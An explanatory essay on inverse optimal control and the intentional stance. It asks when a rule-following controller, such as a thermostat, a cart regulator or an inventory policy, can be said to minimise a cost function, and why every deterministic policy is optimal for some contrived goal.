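# Do rule-following controllers optimise an implicit cost function? How to tell when an as-if objective is really there

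## Controllers, cost functions and three questions about them

A controller is a device or program that turns measurements into actions by some rule. A household thermostat reads the temperature and switches a heater; a cruise control reads a car's speed and moves the throttle. Engineers derive some rules by working out which behaviour would keep a cost low, such as fuel burned or distance from a target. They write others by rule of thumb, and training or natural selection produces still others. An observer can describe many rules, even rules of thumb, as if they were minimising something. Economists, philosophers, control engineers and AI researchers have had reason to ask how much such a description reveals about the system and how much of it the observer has added.

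### A thermostat and a cart

Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on when its sensor reads below 19.5 °C and off when it reads above 20.5 °C. Between those readings it leaves the heater as it was. Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* uses a similar household system to introduce the field's vocabulary. The heater and the house together make up the plant, which is the physical system being controlled. The controller compares the sensor's reading with the desired temperature and computes a signal for the heater. Feedback is the loop in which the heater warms the room and the warmer room changes the reading on which the controller acts next.

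The gap between the thresholds is deliberate. As IEEE's *Bang-bang Control* explains, a controller that responded to any deviation would switch extremely often and wear out its relays, so designers accept wider temperature swings to reduce switching.

A very simple feedback rule can control a system well. The textbook chapter gives the example of a cruise control set to 65 mph. If the controller fixes the throttle in advance, without using the speedometer, the car loses 5 mph on a 1% grade. If it sets the throttle angle to ten times the gap between desired and measured speed, the car loses only about 0.05 mph on the same hill, even though the formula has no term for hills.

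A cart on a straight track makes the mathematics easier. Let x be its distance from a mark, v its velocity and u the push from its motor. The cart has a mass of one unit and no friction, so the push equals the acceleration. A fixed formula steers it:

u = −x − √2·v

The further the cart is from the mark, the harder the motor pushes it back, and the velocity term damps the motion so that the cart settles at the mark. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error, such a mapping from what a system has sensed to what it does is usually called a "policy". Controller, rule and policy mean the same thing here.

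### Being optimal for a cost

A cost function assigns a number to each combination of state and action. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the basic idea of optimal control is to state the goal of control as optimising this number over the long term. A controller is optimal for a given cost function and plant if no other controller achieves a lower total cost.

For the cart, a natural choice is x² + u², which charges for distance from the mark and for effort. It belongs to the family of quadratic costs that the lecture notes *LQR* treat (the letters stand for "linear quadratic regulator"). The cart's formula turns out to be optimal for it, and the proof is short. Define V = √2·x² + 2xv + √2·v². Since velocity is the rate of change of x, and the push is the rate of change of v, every possible motion of the cart satisfies

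x² + u² = (u + x + √2·v)² − dV/dt

For any controller that brings the cart to rest at the mark, adding this up over time gives a total cost equal to the starting value of V plus the accumulated square. (A controller that never does so has an infinite total cost.) The starting value depends only on where the cart begins and how fast it is moving. The square is never negative, and it is zero at every moment exactly when u = −x − √2·v throughout.

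The thermostat also minimises a simple cost function. Suppose the room warms by 2 °C an hour with the heater on and cools by 2 °C an hour with it off. The cost is the squared distance from 20 °C, added up over time in hours, plus a fixed penalty k for each switch of the heater. If the heater switches at h degrees either side of 20 °C, the temperature zigzags between those limits, the squared distance averages h²/3, and there are 1/h switches an hour. The hourly cost is therefore h²/3 + k/h, which is lowest when h³ = 3k/2. The thermostat's half-degree margin is optimal if k = 1/12, which makes one switch as bad as five minutes spent one degree away from 20 °C.

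Reinforcement learning has a general framework for problems like these, the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto set out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The goal is to maximise the expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed. "Markov" means that what comes next depends on the past only through the present state and action, so the thermostat's state has to include whether the heater is on as well as the temperature.

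Sutton and Barto place the reward outside the agent because it defines the agent's task. They count its computation as part of the environment even when it physically happens inside an animal or a robot. Calling a policy optimal for a reward therefore means that no other policy does better at that task, which leaves open whether anything in the policy represents the reward.

### The as-if reading

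The thermostat now has two descriptions, a rule (if the room is cold, heat it) and a goal (keep the room near 20 °C). McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) stress in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that mechanistic and goal-based descriptions are different kinds of explanation for the same behaviour of the same system, rather than competing hypotheses.

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of the second kind in *Essays in Positive Economics* (1953). He proposed predicting an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player knows the formulas for the best directions of travel, judges the angles exactly by eye and calculates extremely fast. Friedman did not believe that players do this. He was confident in the predictions because a player who could not reach essentially the same result by some means would not be an expert. He argued likewise that firms behave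 as if they were maximising expected returns, whatever their managers think they are doing. A critic in Evonomics, an economics magazine, replied that we learn nothing about billiard players from the analogy. That seems right but also compatible with Friedman's point, which was about predicting shots.

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971), the classic statement in philosophy, describes three ways of predicting a chess computer. One can trace the energy through its circuits (the physical stance), follow its program (the design stance), or assume that it has certain information and goals and ask which move would be most rational (the intentional stance). Dennett thought the best chess computers of the time were already too complex for the first two methods, so an opponent had to use the third. He added that calling something an intentional system does not imply that it really has beliefs and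 desires, only that one can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing them to it.

Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) applied the idea to the thermostat, explaining that it shuts off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is as warm as it wants. But he saw that this method might count too many things as agents. A lectern can also be described as a rational agent that desires to stay where it is, and the prediction that it will stay there comes true. Dennett answered that the stance adds no predictive power in this case, because everybody already knew what the lectern would do and chose the desire to fit. In his view, people are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it then works is an objective fact.

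### Three questions

Much of the disagreement about as-if descriptions comes from running together three questions:

1. Does some cost exist for which the rule is optimal?
2. Does citing that cost describe or predict the behaviour better than citing the rule?
3. Is the cost present in the system, so that it makes a difference to what the system does?

The calculation above shows that a cost function exists for the thermostat, but this is a weak result because cost functions are so easy to find. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that even a broken thermostat, stuck on an output of 20°, can be seen as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20°. They also recall an old observation about inferring rewards from behaviour, that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because every action is then equally good.

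Does the cost function describe the controller better than the rule does? Predicting the thermostat's behaviour from the cost function requires the target, the penalty for each switch and the rates at which the room warms and cools. Minimising the cost then gives thresholds of 19.5 and 20.5 °C, which the rule already states. The looser goal, "keep the room near 20 °C", does better, because someone who has never seen the thresholds can use it to predict that an open window in January will keep the heater running longer. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) accordingly treats the thermostat as a borderline case, in which the reactive description and the goal description are about equally simple.

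The looser goal also makes wrong predictions in cases where the rule does not. One of the textbook's authors had new ovens installed against the wall behind his thermostat, and now freezes in his study whenever dinner is baking on a cold day. The rule "if the sensor is cold, heat" predicts this, but the goal "keep the house warm" does not. Changing the goal to "keep the sensor near 20 °C" fixes the prediction, but that goal hardly differs from the rule. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* points out that an animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and that it is not credible that physiology would find anything common to just those episodes. Describing the animal as seeking food groups them together. In the thermostat, a single mechanism already explains every switch, so there is nothing left for a goal to unify.

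Some critics doubt that the comparison can have an objective answer. Abel and colleagues argue that what counts as meaningful pursuit of a goal always depends on a prior, arbitrary choice. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar conclusion, partly because no level of detail is the natural one for describing a goal. A mouse heading for cheese may be after this piece, any piece, or relief from hunger. The room and the sensor pose the same difficulty on a small scale. The critics are right that someone has to choose the candidate goals and the standard of comparison. But once those are fixed, the observer no longer decides which description predicts better. This was Dennett's point about the success of the stance.

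The remaining question is whether the cost function is present in the device. Suppose the thermostat is moved to a draughtier house with a stronger heater, where the temperature rises and falls twice as fast. If the device calculated its thresholds from the cost function, using the new rate and the same switching penalty of five minutes, it would widen its margin from 0.5 to about 0.63 degrees. The actual thermostat still switches at 19.5 and 20.5. An observer can keep calling it optimal only by cutting the switching penalty to two and a half minutes. That changes the cost function while the device stays the same, so the cost function was never part of the device. Dennett makes the related observation that the same mechanism, attached to other inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little inside it is specific to warmth.

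A good goal description also doesn't settle whether the goal is present in the system. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network can play at a high level without searching through future moves, and they class it as entirely reactive. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" takes one line. The goal is a far better description, but it leaves open whether anything in the weights encodes winning.

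Dennett would resist part of this division. He called it a Sisyphean labour to separate systems that really have beliefs from those we merely treat as if they had them, and held that to be a believer is just to be reliably predictable from the intentional stance. Yet in the same essay he distinguished two empirical claims. He thought it beyond doubt that people's behaviour shows a real pattern, visible from the intentional stance, and plausible but unproven that a second pattern of roughly the same shape, inside the brain, produces it. Rajcic and Søgaard find the same split in current work on AI between behavioural approaches, which estimate goal-directedness from what a system does, and mechanistic ones, which probe its internal states.

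Three carts that move in exactly the same way illustrate three kinds of objective. An as-if objective is a cost for which the observed behaviour is optimal or nearly so, whatever goes on inside the system. The first cart's builder adjusted two numbers by hand until the cart stopped smoothly, and happened to end at 1 and √2, so x² + u² is an as-if objective for that cart. An embedded objective is a cost that shaped the rule through design, training or selection but plays no part when the system acts. The second cart's engineer minimised x² + u² on paper and stored only the two resulting numbers in the cart. An explicit objective is a goal or cost that the system encodes in its own states and uses to evaluate and choose actions. The third cart's computer holds x² + u² in memory and, at every instant, compares possible pushes by the total cost each would lead to. How much encoding and evaluation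 an explicit objective requires is disputed, and a thermostat with a temperature dial is a borderline case.

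## Which feedback rules minimise some simple cost

The cart's gains of 1 and √2 are optimal for x² + u², a cost that someone could write down without seeing the rule. A builder tuning by hand might just as well have chosen gains of 1 and 1, which also bring the cart to rest at the mark. Control engineers can determine exactly whether those gains minimise a cost as simple as x² + u². They have studied such questions since the 1960s under the name inverse optimal control.

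### From a cost to a gain

The cart is a case of the linear-quadratic problem. The state z is a list of numbers (for the cart, position and velocity), and the plant obeys z′ = Az + Bu, where u lists the controls. The matrix A describes how the plant moves when left alone, and B describes how the controls act on it. The cost per unit of time is zᵀQz + uᵀRu, where Q sets the penalty on the state and R sets the penalty on effort. The state penalty zᵀQz must never be negative, and the effort penalty uᵀRu must be positive whenever u is not zero.

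Suppose that the lowest total cost obtainable from state z is zᵀPz, for some matrix P. The best control at any moment minimises the present charge plus the rate at which the remaining cost changes:

zᵀQz + uᵀRu + 2zᵀP(Az + Bu)

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −Kz, with K = R⁻¹BᵀP. Along the best path the remaining cost falls exactly as fast as charges accrue, so the expression must equal zero there, which gives an equation for P:

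AᵀP + PA + Q − PBR⁻¹BᵀP = 0

This is the Riccati equation. An engineer solves it once, and the controller then only has to store K and multiply.

### Kalman's theorem

In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), Rudolf Kalman reversed the problem by asking for all the costs that make a given control law optimal. He assumed continuous time, a linear plant and a linear law that are both constant over time, a single control, a state that the controller can measure, and quadratic costs with constant coefficients.

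Kalman's test uses a quantity called the return difference. To find it, we cut the loop at the motor and replace the controller's signal with one that oscillates with amplitude one and frequency ω. The plant moves, and the controller computes a new signal from that motion. The return difference is the signal fed in minus the signal that comes back, or 1 + K(iωI − A)⁻¹B, where i is the square root of −1 and I is the identity matrix. He proved that a stable law is optimal exactly when the size of its return difference is at least one at every frequency.

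One direction of the proof is easy to follow. If a law is optimal for zᵀQz + u², the Riccati equation can be rearranged into

|return difference|² = 1 + state charge

where the state charge is what Q assigns to the oscillation that the unit push causes in the plant. A Q that never produces negative charges cannot bring the right-hand side below one. The harder direction is that whenever the inequality holds, such a Q exists.

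The loop's sensitivity is the fraction of a disturbance at the motor that remains after the controller responds, and it equals the reciprocal of the return difference. A control law is therefore optimal in Kalman's sense if and only if its feedback never amplifies a disturbance entering at the motor. Kalman valued this result because it linked optimality to the older view of feedback as a way to reduce the effect of variations in components.

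Optimality of this kind guarantees that a loop stays stable despite some lag or extra strength in its feedback. By the standard formulas in *Safe Stabilizing Linear Feedback* (2026), if the sensitivity stays below γ, the feedback signal can lag by at least 2·arcsin(1/(2γ)) before the loop becomes unstable, and its strength can grow by a factor of at least γ/(γ − 1). As γ approaches one, these limits approach 60 degrees and infinity, so an engineer who knows only that a law is optimal for some cost in Kalman's class knows that a motor ten times as strong would not destabilise it.

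### Which carts pass

Let the cart's rule be u = −k₁x − k₂v, with both gains positive so that the cart settles at the mark. A unit push at frequency ω moves the unsteered cart back and forth with a position amplitude of 1/ω² and a velocity amplitude of 1/ω. The return difference satisfies

|return difference|² = 1 + k₁²/ω⁴ + (k₂² − 2k₁)/ω²

At high frequencies the last term outweighs the one before it, so the inequality holds at every frequency only if k₂² ≥ 2k₁. The cost can be read off the same line, because 1/ω⁴ is the squared position amplitude and 1/ω² the squared velocity amplitude:

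k₁²x² + (k₂² − 2k₁)v² + u²

With gains of 1 and √2, the velocity term is zero and the cost is again x² + u². Gains of 1 and 2 give x² + 2v² + u², a sensible cost that penalises the cart's distance, speed and effort. Gains of 1 and 1 give x² − v² + u², which rewards speed.

Kalman's condition amounts to a minimum level of damping. A cart released from rest one metre from the mark overshoots it by about 4 cm if it only just meets the condition, and by 16 cm with both gains set to 1. With those gains, the feedback also makes the effect of a disturbance at √2 radians per second about 15% larger than with no controller.

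Adding a multiple of xv to the (1, 1) cart's cost gives infinitely many other quadratic costs, but all of them contain the reward for speed. They also rank controllers that end at the mark in the same way, because xv is half the rate of change of x², so its total for any such controller depends only on where the cart started.

### Several controls and a spiral

Antony Jameson and Eliezer Kreindler extended the analysis to several controls in 1973. Cao, Li and colleagues restate Jameson and Kreindler's conditions in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025). For a rule u = −Kz to have effort weights R and a matrix P that satisfy K = R⁻¹BᵀP, KB must have a full set of real eigenvectors (directions that it stretches or shrinks without turning them), no negative eigenvalues, and the same rank as K.

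For the cart, KB is the number k₂, so every damped cart meets the conditions, including the (1, 1) cart. This is consistent with Kalman's result because these conditions don't fix the sign of the state weights in Q. As Cao and colleagues note, the recovered Q may reward some states and may have to vary over time. The new restriction is on eigenvectors, and only a system with at least two controls can violate it.

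Consider a point in the plane whose velocity the controller sets directly, so that the plant is z′ = u and z = (x, y). The rule is

u₁ = −x + y,  u₂ = −x − y

Under this rule the point spirals clockwise into the origin, turning one radian per unit of time while its distance from the origin shrinks by a factor of e. The rule is stable, but no choice of Q and R makes it optimal, because its gain matrix has the complex eigenvalues 1 + i and 1 − i.

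In this plant K = R⁻¹P, so an optimal rule always moves the point straight downhill on the surface zᵀPz, with R defining how to measure steepness. The surface is a bowl, perhaps an elongated one, with axes along which downhill leads directly to the bottom. A path can bend towards an axis but cannot cross it, so it never circles the origin. The spiral also wastes control effort. Under the cost x² + y² + u₁² + u₂², starting at distance one from the origin, the rule u = −z has a total cost of 1 and the spiral has a total cost of 1.5. Both rules keep the point at the same distance from the origin at every moment, so the extra 0.5 comes entirely from the turning.

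### How a cross term removes the obstacles

All these exclusions depend on the cost having separate terms for state and effort. Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, also allowed products of the two and showed that every linear rule acting on the present state is then optimal for some quadratic cost. If the cost may also contain derivatives of the control, the result extends to controllers with internal dynamics.

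With a cross term 2uᵀSz in the cost, the optimal gain becomes K = R⁻¹(BᵀP + S). The matrix S can be anything, so it can supply whatever BᵀP is unable to. In the extreme case P is zero and S supplies everything, and the cost becomes

(u + Kz)ᵀR(u + Kz)

With one control and R = 1, this is (u + Kz)², the squared departure from the rule. It is a trivial cost, meaning one built from the rule itself. It is zero when the controller follows the rule and positive otherwise, so we learn nothing about the controller from knowing that it minimises this cost.

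Cross terms need not be so blatant. The (1, 1) cart is optimal for

x² + xu + u²

which is never negative. To see why, note that the rate of change of xv is v² + xu. Over a whole run that ends at the mark, the total of xu is therefore minus the total of v², apart from an amount fixed by the starting state. The new cost ranks such runs exactly as x² − v² + u² does. The reward for speed has turned into a discount for pushing towards the mark, since xu is negative when push and displacement have opposite signs.

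The spiral has a cost of this kind too:

x² + y² + (u₁ − y)² + (u₂ + x)²

The first two terms penalise distance from the origin. The last two penalise any departure from the velocity (y, −x), which is clockwise circling at one radian per unit of time. The spiral is the best compromise between circling and getting closer to the origin. This cost is positive and compact, but I doubt anyone would have proposed it without first seeing the point turn clockwise.

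### The same question in discrete time

Digital controllers act in steps, so the continuous-time results do not apply to them unchanged. For the plant x₊ = x + u, where x₊ is the position one step later, the rule u = −x/2 halves the distance at each step. This rule minimises the total of x² + 2u² over all steps, but its return difference drops to 0.75 for a signal that changes sign at every step. Kalman's inequality requires at least 1, so it is not the right test here.

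Some stable rules do not minimise any cost that penalises state and effort separately. If each step adds u to x, the rule u = −1.5x overshoots zero and leaves the state half as far away on the other side. The rule u = −x would reach zero in one step with a smaller push, so u = −1.5x cannot minimise any cost of the form qx² + ru² with positive q and r.

Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Constrained Control and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, proved that with a cross term every stabilising linear rule in discrete time has a positive-definite quadratic cost, one that is positive unless state and control are both zero. They wanted such costs for model predictive control, in which a computer solves a fresh optimisation problem at every step. Their proof treats the existing rule as part of the plant and asks what would make any further push unprofitable. For the overshooting rule it runs as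 follows:

1. Write w for the extra push beyond the rule, so that w = u + 1.5x. The next position is −0.5x + w.
2. Choose any positive charge on the state, say 1.5x². If w stays at zero, the squared distance falls to a quarter at each step, and the charges add up to 2x².
3. An extra push now changes the later charges to 2(−0.5x + w)², which is 0.5x² − 2xw + 2w². A small push in the direction of x would therefore save 2xw.
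4. Cancel that saving with a charge of 2xw, and add 2w² to keep the whole cost positive. The total is now 2x² + 4w², which is lowest when w is zero.

In terms of x and u, this cost is x² + 2(u + 2x)². The general proof uses the same construction with matrices. It starts from an arbitrary positive-definite penalty on the state, solves a linear equation for the total cost, and makes the penalty on w large enough. A separate theorem in the same paper proves the continuous-time version.

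Their second proof starts from the trivial cost, which in the example is 4(u + 1.5x)². Adding 2x² − 2x₊², the amount by which 2x² falls during the step, again gives the positive-definite cost x² + 2(u + 2x)². Over a run that ends at the mark, the added amounts total 2x² evaluated at the starting position, whatever the controller does. The two costs therefore differ only by a constant over the run, so the same controller is best under both.

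Zanon and Bemporad show that the total of any matching cost equals a starting amount plus weighted squared departures from the rule. This does not make every positive-definite matching cost a sham, because the cart's x² + u² has the same property in continuous time, and the proof of its optimality used it. x² + u² differs in that it can be stated without mentioning the gains.

The trivial cost also fits rules that fail to stabilise the plant. In an example from the same paper, the plant is x₊ = 0.9x + 0.1u and the rule is u = 2x, so the state grows by 10% at each step. The cost (u − 2x)² stays at zero if the controller follows the rule. If the state must settle at zero, the best controller is u ≈ 0.09x, with a total cost of 21x². Whether a rule counts as optimal can depend on which other controllers are allowed, as well as on the cost.

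### Nonlinear rules

For nonlinear plants, computing the optimal rule for a given cost function is usually impractical. Kim, Todorovski and Krstić (2025) note in *Inverse Optimal Feedback and Gain Margins for Unicycle Stabilization* that storing a solution on a uniform grid would take at least a terabyte for a robot arm with more than three degrees of freedom. Engineers therefore often design a stable rule first and then look for a cost function that it minimises.

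The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along every motion of the controlled system. For a pendulum with friction, energy is such a function. Hallinan, Watson and Lestas (2023) set out the main theorem in *Inverse Optimal Control and Passivity-Based Design for Converter-Based Microgrids*. If the rule pushes in the direction that reduces V, with a strength proportional to V's slope, and V falls quickly enough, then the rule is optimal for a cost with two terms, one quadratic in effort and one that depends on the state and can be calculated from V. The lowest total cost from any starting point is the value of V there.

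A one-dimensional case shows how little this can amount to. Let the plant be x′ = u and the rule u = −x³. Then

x⁶ + u² = (u + x³)² − d/dt(x⁴/2)

so the rule minimises x⁶ + u² among controllers that bring x to zero. The same algebra works for any rule u = −k(x) that always pushes towards zero, and the cost is k(x)² + u². There is no cross term, and state and effort carry separate positive charges. Even so, the state charge is simply the square of the rule.

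In higher dimensions, the theorem excludes some rules. Hallinan and colleagues point out that an arbitrary stabilising rule may not have the required form, and then it cannot be interpreted this way. The spiral is an example because, with a fixed quadratic penalty on effort, its velocity is not the downhill direction on any surface.

Kim and colleagues apply the method to parking a unicycle, a vehicle that can roll forwards or backwards and turn but cannot slide sideways. They describe its state by the distance ρ to the parking spot and two angles, and choose a V that combines the three. Let a be the rate at which V changes per unit of speed divided by ρ, and b the rate at which it changes per unit of steering. In the simplest version, the rule sets the speed to −ρa and the steering rate to −b, and it minimises

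a² + b² + (speed/ρ)² + (steering rate)²

Such costs are called meaningful because they are zero when the vehicle is parked and still, and positive otherwise. In simulations the vehicle often backs up to realign itself before approaching, and from one starting position its path resembles reverse parallel parking.

Other penalties on control effort give other feedback rules. A penalty that grows faster than quadratically cut control effort nearly threefold, and another kept speed and steering below fixed limits. The vehicle's path stayed nearly the same in each case, so an observer who saw only the path would have trouble telling which cost the vehicle was minimising. *Families of Control-Cost-Parametrized Inverse-Optimal Universal Stabilizers* (2026) generalises the choice of penalty. Given a suitable V and a chosen penalty on the control, its main theorem supplies a stabilising rule and the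 state penalty that makes the rule the unique optimum.

As with the growing state above, it matters which controls the rule is compared with. *Global Exponential and Inverse Optimal Stabilization of a 3D Nonholonomic Vehicle* (2026) extends the result to vehicles moving in three dimensions, but proves optimality only among controls that drive the state to zero.

The weak point of this approach is the designer's choice of V. Designers choose V because it proves stability, and the shape of the cost follows from that choice. In *Control Lyapunov Functions for Optimality in Sontag-Type Control*, Bongard and Lohmann (2026) observe that the effect of this choice on performance is unclear, and they propose taking V from a linear-quadratic design. The resulting rule minimises an ordinary quadratic cost near the target, and the cost depends on V only further out. This seems to be an improvement, since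 someone picks at least part of the cost before the rule exists.

### If-then rules

Some threshold rules are optimal for ordinary costs, even though they look less like optimisation than smooth feedback does. A shopkeeper might order enough to bring the stock up to 20 whenever fewer than 10 items are left, and otherwise order nothing. Inventory theorists call this an (s, S) policy, here with s = 10 and S = 20.

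A fixed charge per order explains the gap between the two numbers. Suppose one period is left, a stock of y items costs (y − 20)² in storage and lost sales, and each order costs 100 whatever its size, ignoring the price of the items. Restocking from x to 20 saves (x − 20)², which exceeds 100 only when x is below 10.

The problem is harder with many periods and random demand, because an order today affects the need for orders later. Herbert Scarf proved in 1960 that the optimal policy still has the (s, S) form, as *On the stochastic inventory problem under order capacity constraints* (2023) recounts. Fixed charges put dips in the graph of future costs, and a dip might make it worthwhile to order at one stock level but not at a slightly lower one. Scarf introduced a property called K-convexity, where K is the fixed charge. It requires the graph to stay on or below any straight line drawn from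 one of its points to a spot K above a later point. Dips can still occur, but above the reorder point none is deep enough to repay the fixed charge.

According to *A Note on the Optimality of (S, s) Policies in Inventory Theory*, Scarf's proof needs only mild assumptions about cost. Ordering must cost a fixed charge plus a constant price per item, and the expected cost of storage and shortages must be convex, so that each further step away from the best level costs at least as much as the one before. *Optimality of (s, S) Policies in the Infinite Horizon Dynamic Inventory Problem* extends the result to a business with no final period. Limiting the size of orders makes the problem harder and the structure of the best policy more complicated.

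The thermostat's thresholds have a similar explanation, with wear from switching in place of the charge for an order. The earlier calculation assumed that the room warms and cools equally fast. To allow for different rates, let w be the half-width of the band, h the weight on squared discomfort, F the cost of a full on-off cycle, and s the sum of the reciprocals of the heating and cooling rates (not the shopkeeper's s). A cycle then lasts 2ws hours, and the average cost per hour is

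h·w²/3 + F/(2ws)

which is lowest when

F = (4/3)·h·s·w³

If the room warms and cools at 6 °C an hour, s is 1/3, and a band of ±0.5 °C is optimal when F/h is about 0.056. The switching cost of one cycle then equals the cost of spending a little over three minutes one degree away from the target. *Comfort and Energy Optimizing Control of Thermal Systems* (Deng, 2010) uses the same kind of cost for air conditioning, averaging squared temperature error and switching costs over a cycle.

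Every band width is optimal for some F, so the width alone can never show that a thermostat is not optimal. But F grows with the cube of w, so an owner who installs a thermostat with twice the band acts as if each cycle cost eight times as much. *Evaluating Thermostats' Deadbands Using HVAC Hardware-In-the-Loop Experiment for Advanced Control Strategies* compared five commercial thermostats on a residential heat pump and found that they cycled differently according to their bands. The bands more likely differ because manufacturers chose different settings than because their customers differ so much in how they feel about relay switching.

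As with the draughtier house, new heating and cooling rates change the best band, but keeping the old one can add little to the cost. If the same room warms at 10 °C an hour and cools at 2 °C an hour on a milder day, with F/h unchanged, the best half-width falls to about 0.41 degrees. Keeping it at 0.5 raises the cost only about 4% above the minimum. Deng found that the best switching limits for an air conditioner also vary with operating conditions, and developed a method that adjusts the switching times as the system runs.

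### Which costs to allow

Whether a rule minimises a simple cost depends on what counts as a cost, and the literature has no single standard. In *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System*, Karafyllis, Vokos and Krstic (2024) count a cost for a linear system as meaningful if it is the sum of two quadratic terms, one in the state and one in the control, that both grow with any departure from zero. They recall Kalman's finding that, by this standard, not every stabilising rule is optimal. Every stabilising rule is optimal if one also allows the positive-definite costs of Zanon and Bemporad, which may contain cross terms.

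Banning cross terms, which multiply state by control, would be too strict. If a digital controller holds the cart's push constant for a tenth of a second, the cart's position during that interval depends on both its starting state and the push. Adding up x² + u² over the interval then produces a cross term, although the original cost had none. The example of u = −x³ also shows that a cost without cross terms can still merely restate the rule.

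Casti (1974), in *A Note on the General Inverse Problem of Optimal Control Theory*, encountered the same problem in a more general setting. He derived an equation that every cost matching a given feedback law must satisfy, for a broad class of nonlinear systems, but conceded that the equation is of limited value without further assumptions about the form of the cost.

What optimality implies about a rule also depends on which costs are allowed. Within Kalman's class, an optimal cart is not weakly damped and can tolerate some lag and stronger motors. If arbitrary cross terms are allowed, optimality implies only that a linear rule is stable. If the trivial cost is allowed and the state need not settle, optimality implies nothing about the rule. The trivial cost also works for nonlinear rules and for rules that choose among a finite set of actions.

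## Why every deterministic rule is optimal for some goal, and for many

Any deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in a given state, is optimal for a version of the trivial cost. Suppose the reward is 1 whenever the system takes the action the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. Following the policy then gives a total discounted reward of 1 + γ + γ² + …, the largest possible, and any departure gives less. The policy is therefore the only optimal one, apart from policies that differ from it only in states the system never reaches. Under a constant reward, such as zero everywhere, every policy is optimal.

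Policies that choose actions at random are an exception, because they can tie for best but can never be the only best policy. If it is optimal to stay put with probability one half, then staying and leaving must be equally good, so a policy that always stays does just as well.

### Environments with a success signal

Defining these rewards requires an observer who can list the states and knows how the environment works. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove a similar result without that requirement. They describe a policy only by its inputs and outputs. At each step it produces an action, possibly at random, and receives a sensor reading. Each action may depend on all its past actions and readings. An environment takes in the actions and produces the readings, along with a signal, hidden from the policy, that marks whether success occurs. A policy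 is optimal for an environment if no other policy has a higher chance of succeeding at least once.

The environment need not resemble the system's real surroundings. It describes the beliefs about the world and the goal that we would have to attribute to the system for its behaviour to make sense.

The policies that are uniquely optimal for some environment of this kind are exactly the deterministic ones. To show that every deterministic policy qualifies, McGregor and colleagues construct an environment for each one. As long as the system acts as the policy would, the environment produces a random reading at each step and, with probability 3/4, a success. After the first action that differs from the policy's, success never occurs again.

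The policy has endless attempts, so it succeeds with certainty. Any other policy might depart from it before its first success. Suppose the sensor has two possible readings and a rival copies the policy except after one particular run of three readings. The chance that this run comes up without any success along the way is (1/8)³. The rival still has a last chance of success on the step where it departs from the policy, and that chance fails one time in four. The rival therefore has a 1 in 2,048 chance of never succeeding, so it is worse than the original.

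The converse follows from the same coin-tossing argument. A random policy is a mixture of other policies, and its chance of success is a weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well.

Every deterministic system behaves optimally for some goal, so this property can't be used to recognise agents. McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense" a no-go theorem. They add that their framework has no way to rank the possible descriptions of a system. They also suspect that it is rarely useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying it believes it must act exactly as it does or fail.

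Requiring the attributed beliefs to change rationally as evidence comes in does not exclude any of the contrived descriptions. If a policy is optimal for an environment, then after any course of events it remains optimal for a version of that environment updated by Bayes' rule. The update must, however, assume that no success has occurred yet. For example, suppose that the first step brings an unseen success nine times out of ten, after which only action A can bring another, and that otherwise only action B can bring success. An optimal system chooses B, although A is more likely to work, because A only works when the system has already succeeded.

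### A driver without memory

The theorem compares a policy with every other possible policy. McGregor and colleagues adapt the well-known absent-minded driver puzzle to show what changes when memory is limited. A driver on a motorway with infinitely many identical exits wants to take the second one but cannot remember having passed any.

Without memory, the driver can only continue with some fixed probability p at each exit and turn off otherwise. The driver succeeds by continuing once and then turning off, which has probability p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. A driver who always continues or always turns off never succeeds. The only optimal rule without memory is therefore to toss a fair coin at each exit, which is not a deterministic rule.

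The earlier argument about mixtures fails here because the driver cannot carry out the mixture. Choosing at random between "always continue" and "always turn off" would require tossing one coin at the start and remembering the result, but the driver tosses a new coin at each exit.

The requirement of consistent beliefs also makes some difference in this case. Once the driver has passed the first exit, turning off is certain to succeed in the updated environment. The best memoryless rule for that environment is therefore to turn off, but the driver still decides by tossing coins.

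### Goals about states alone

Restricting the goals can also prevent a rule from being uniquely optimal for any of them. Suppose a system is always in one of two states, A or B, and can either stay or switch to the other. If the reward depends only on the state, "always switch" is never uniquely optimal.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, derives the condition needed for the proof. If the reward depends only on the present state, the system receives the same reward whichever action it takes, so that reward doesn't affect which action is best. A policy is therefore optimal exactly when its action in each state leads to a future at least as valuable as any other action would, assuming the system follows the policy from then on.

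Let V(A) and V(B) be the values of the two states under "always switch". Switching is optimal in A only if V(B) ≥ V(A), and in B only if V(A) ≥ V(B), so if it is optimal in both, the values are equal. Since V(A) = R(A) + γV(B) and V(B) = R(B) + γV(A), the rewards must also be equal, which makes every policy optimal.

"Always stay" fails for the same reason. Only "go to A and stay there" and "go to B and stay there" can be uniquely optimal. An observer who sees the system switch forever can conclude that it is not simply trying to be in a preferred state.

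This conclusion depends on what counts as a state. If the state also records where the system was one step earlier, a reward for being somewhere different from the previous step makes "always switch" uniquely optimal. The reward still depends only on the state, but the state now includes the information about actions that the restriction was meant to exclude.

### Tasks that no reward expresses

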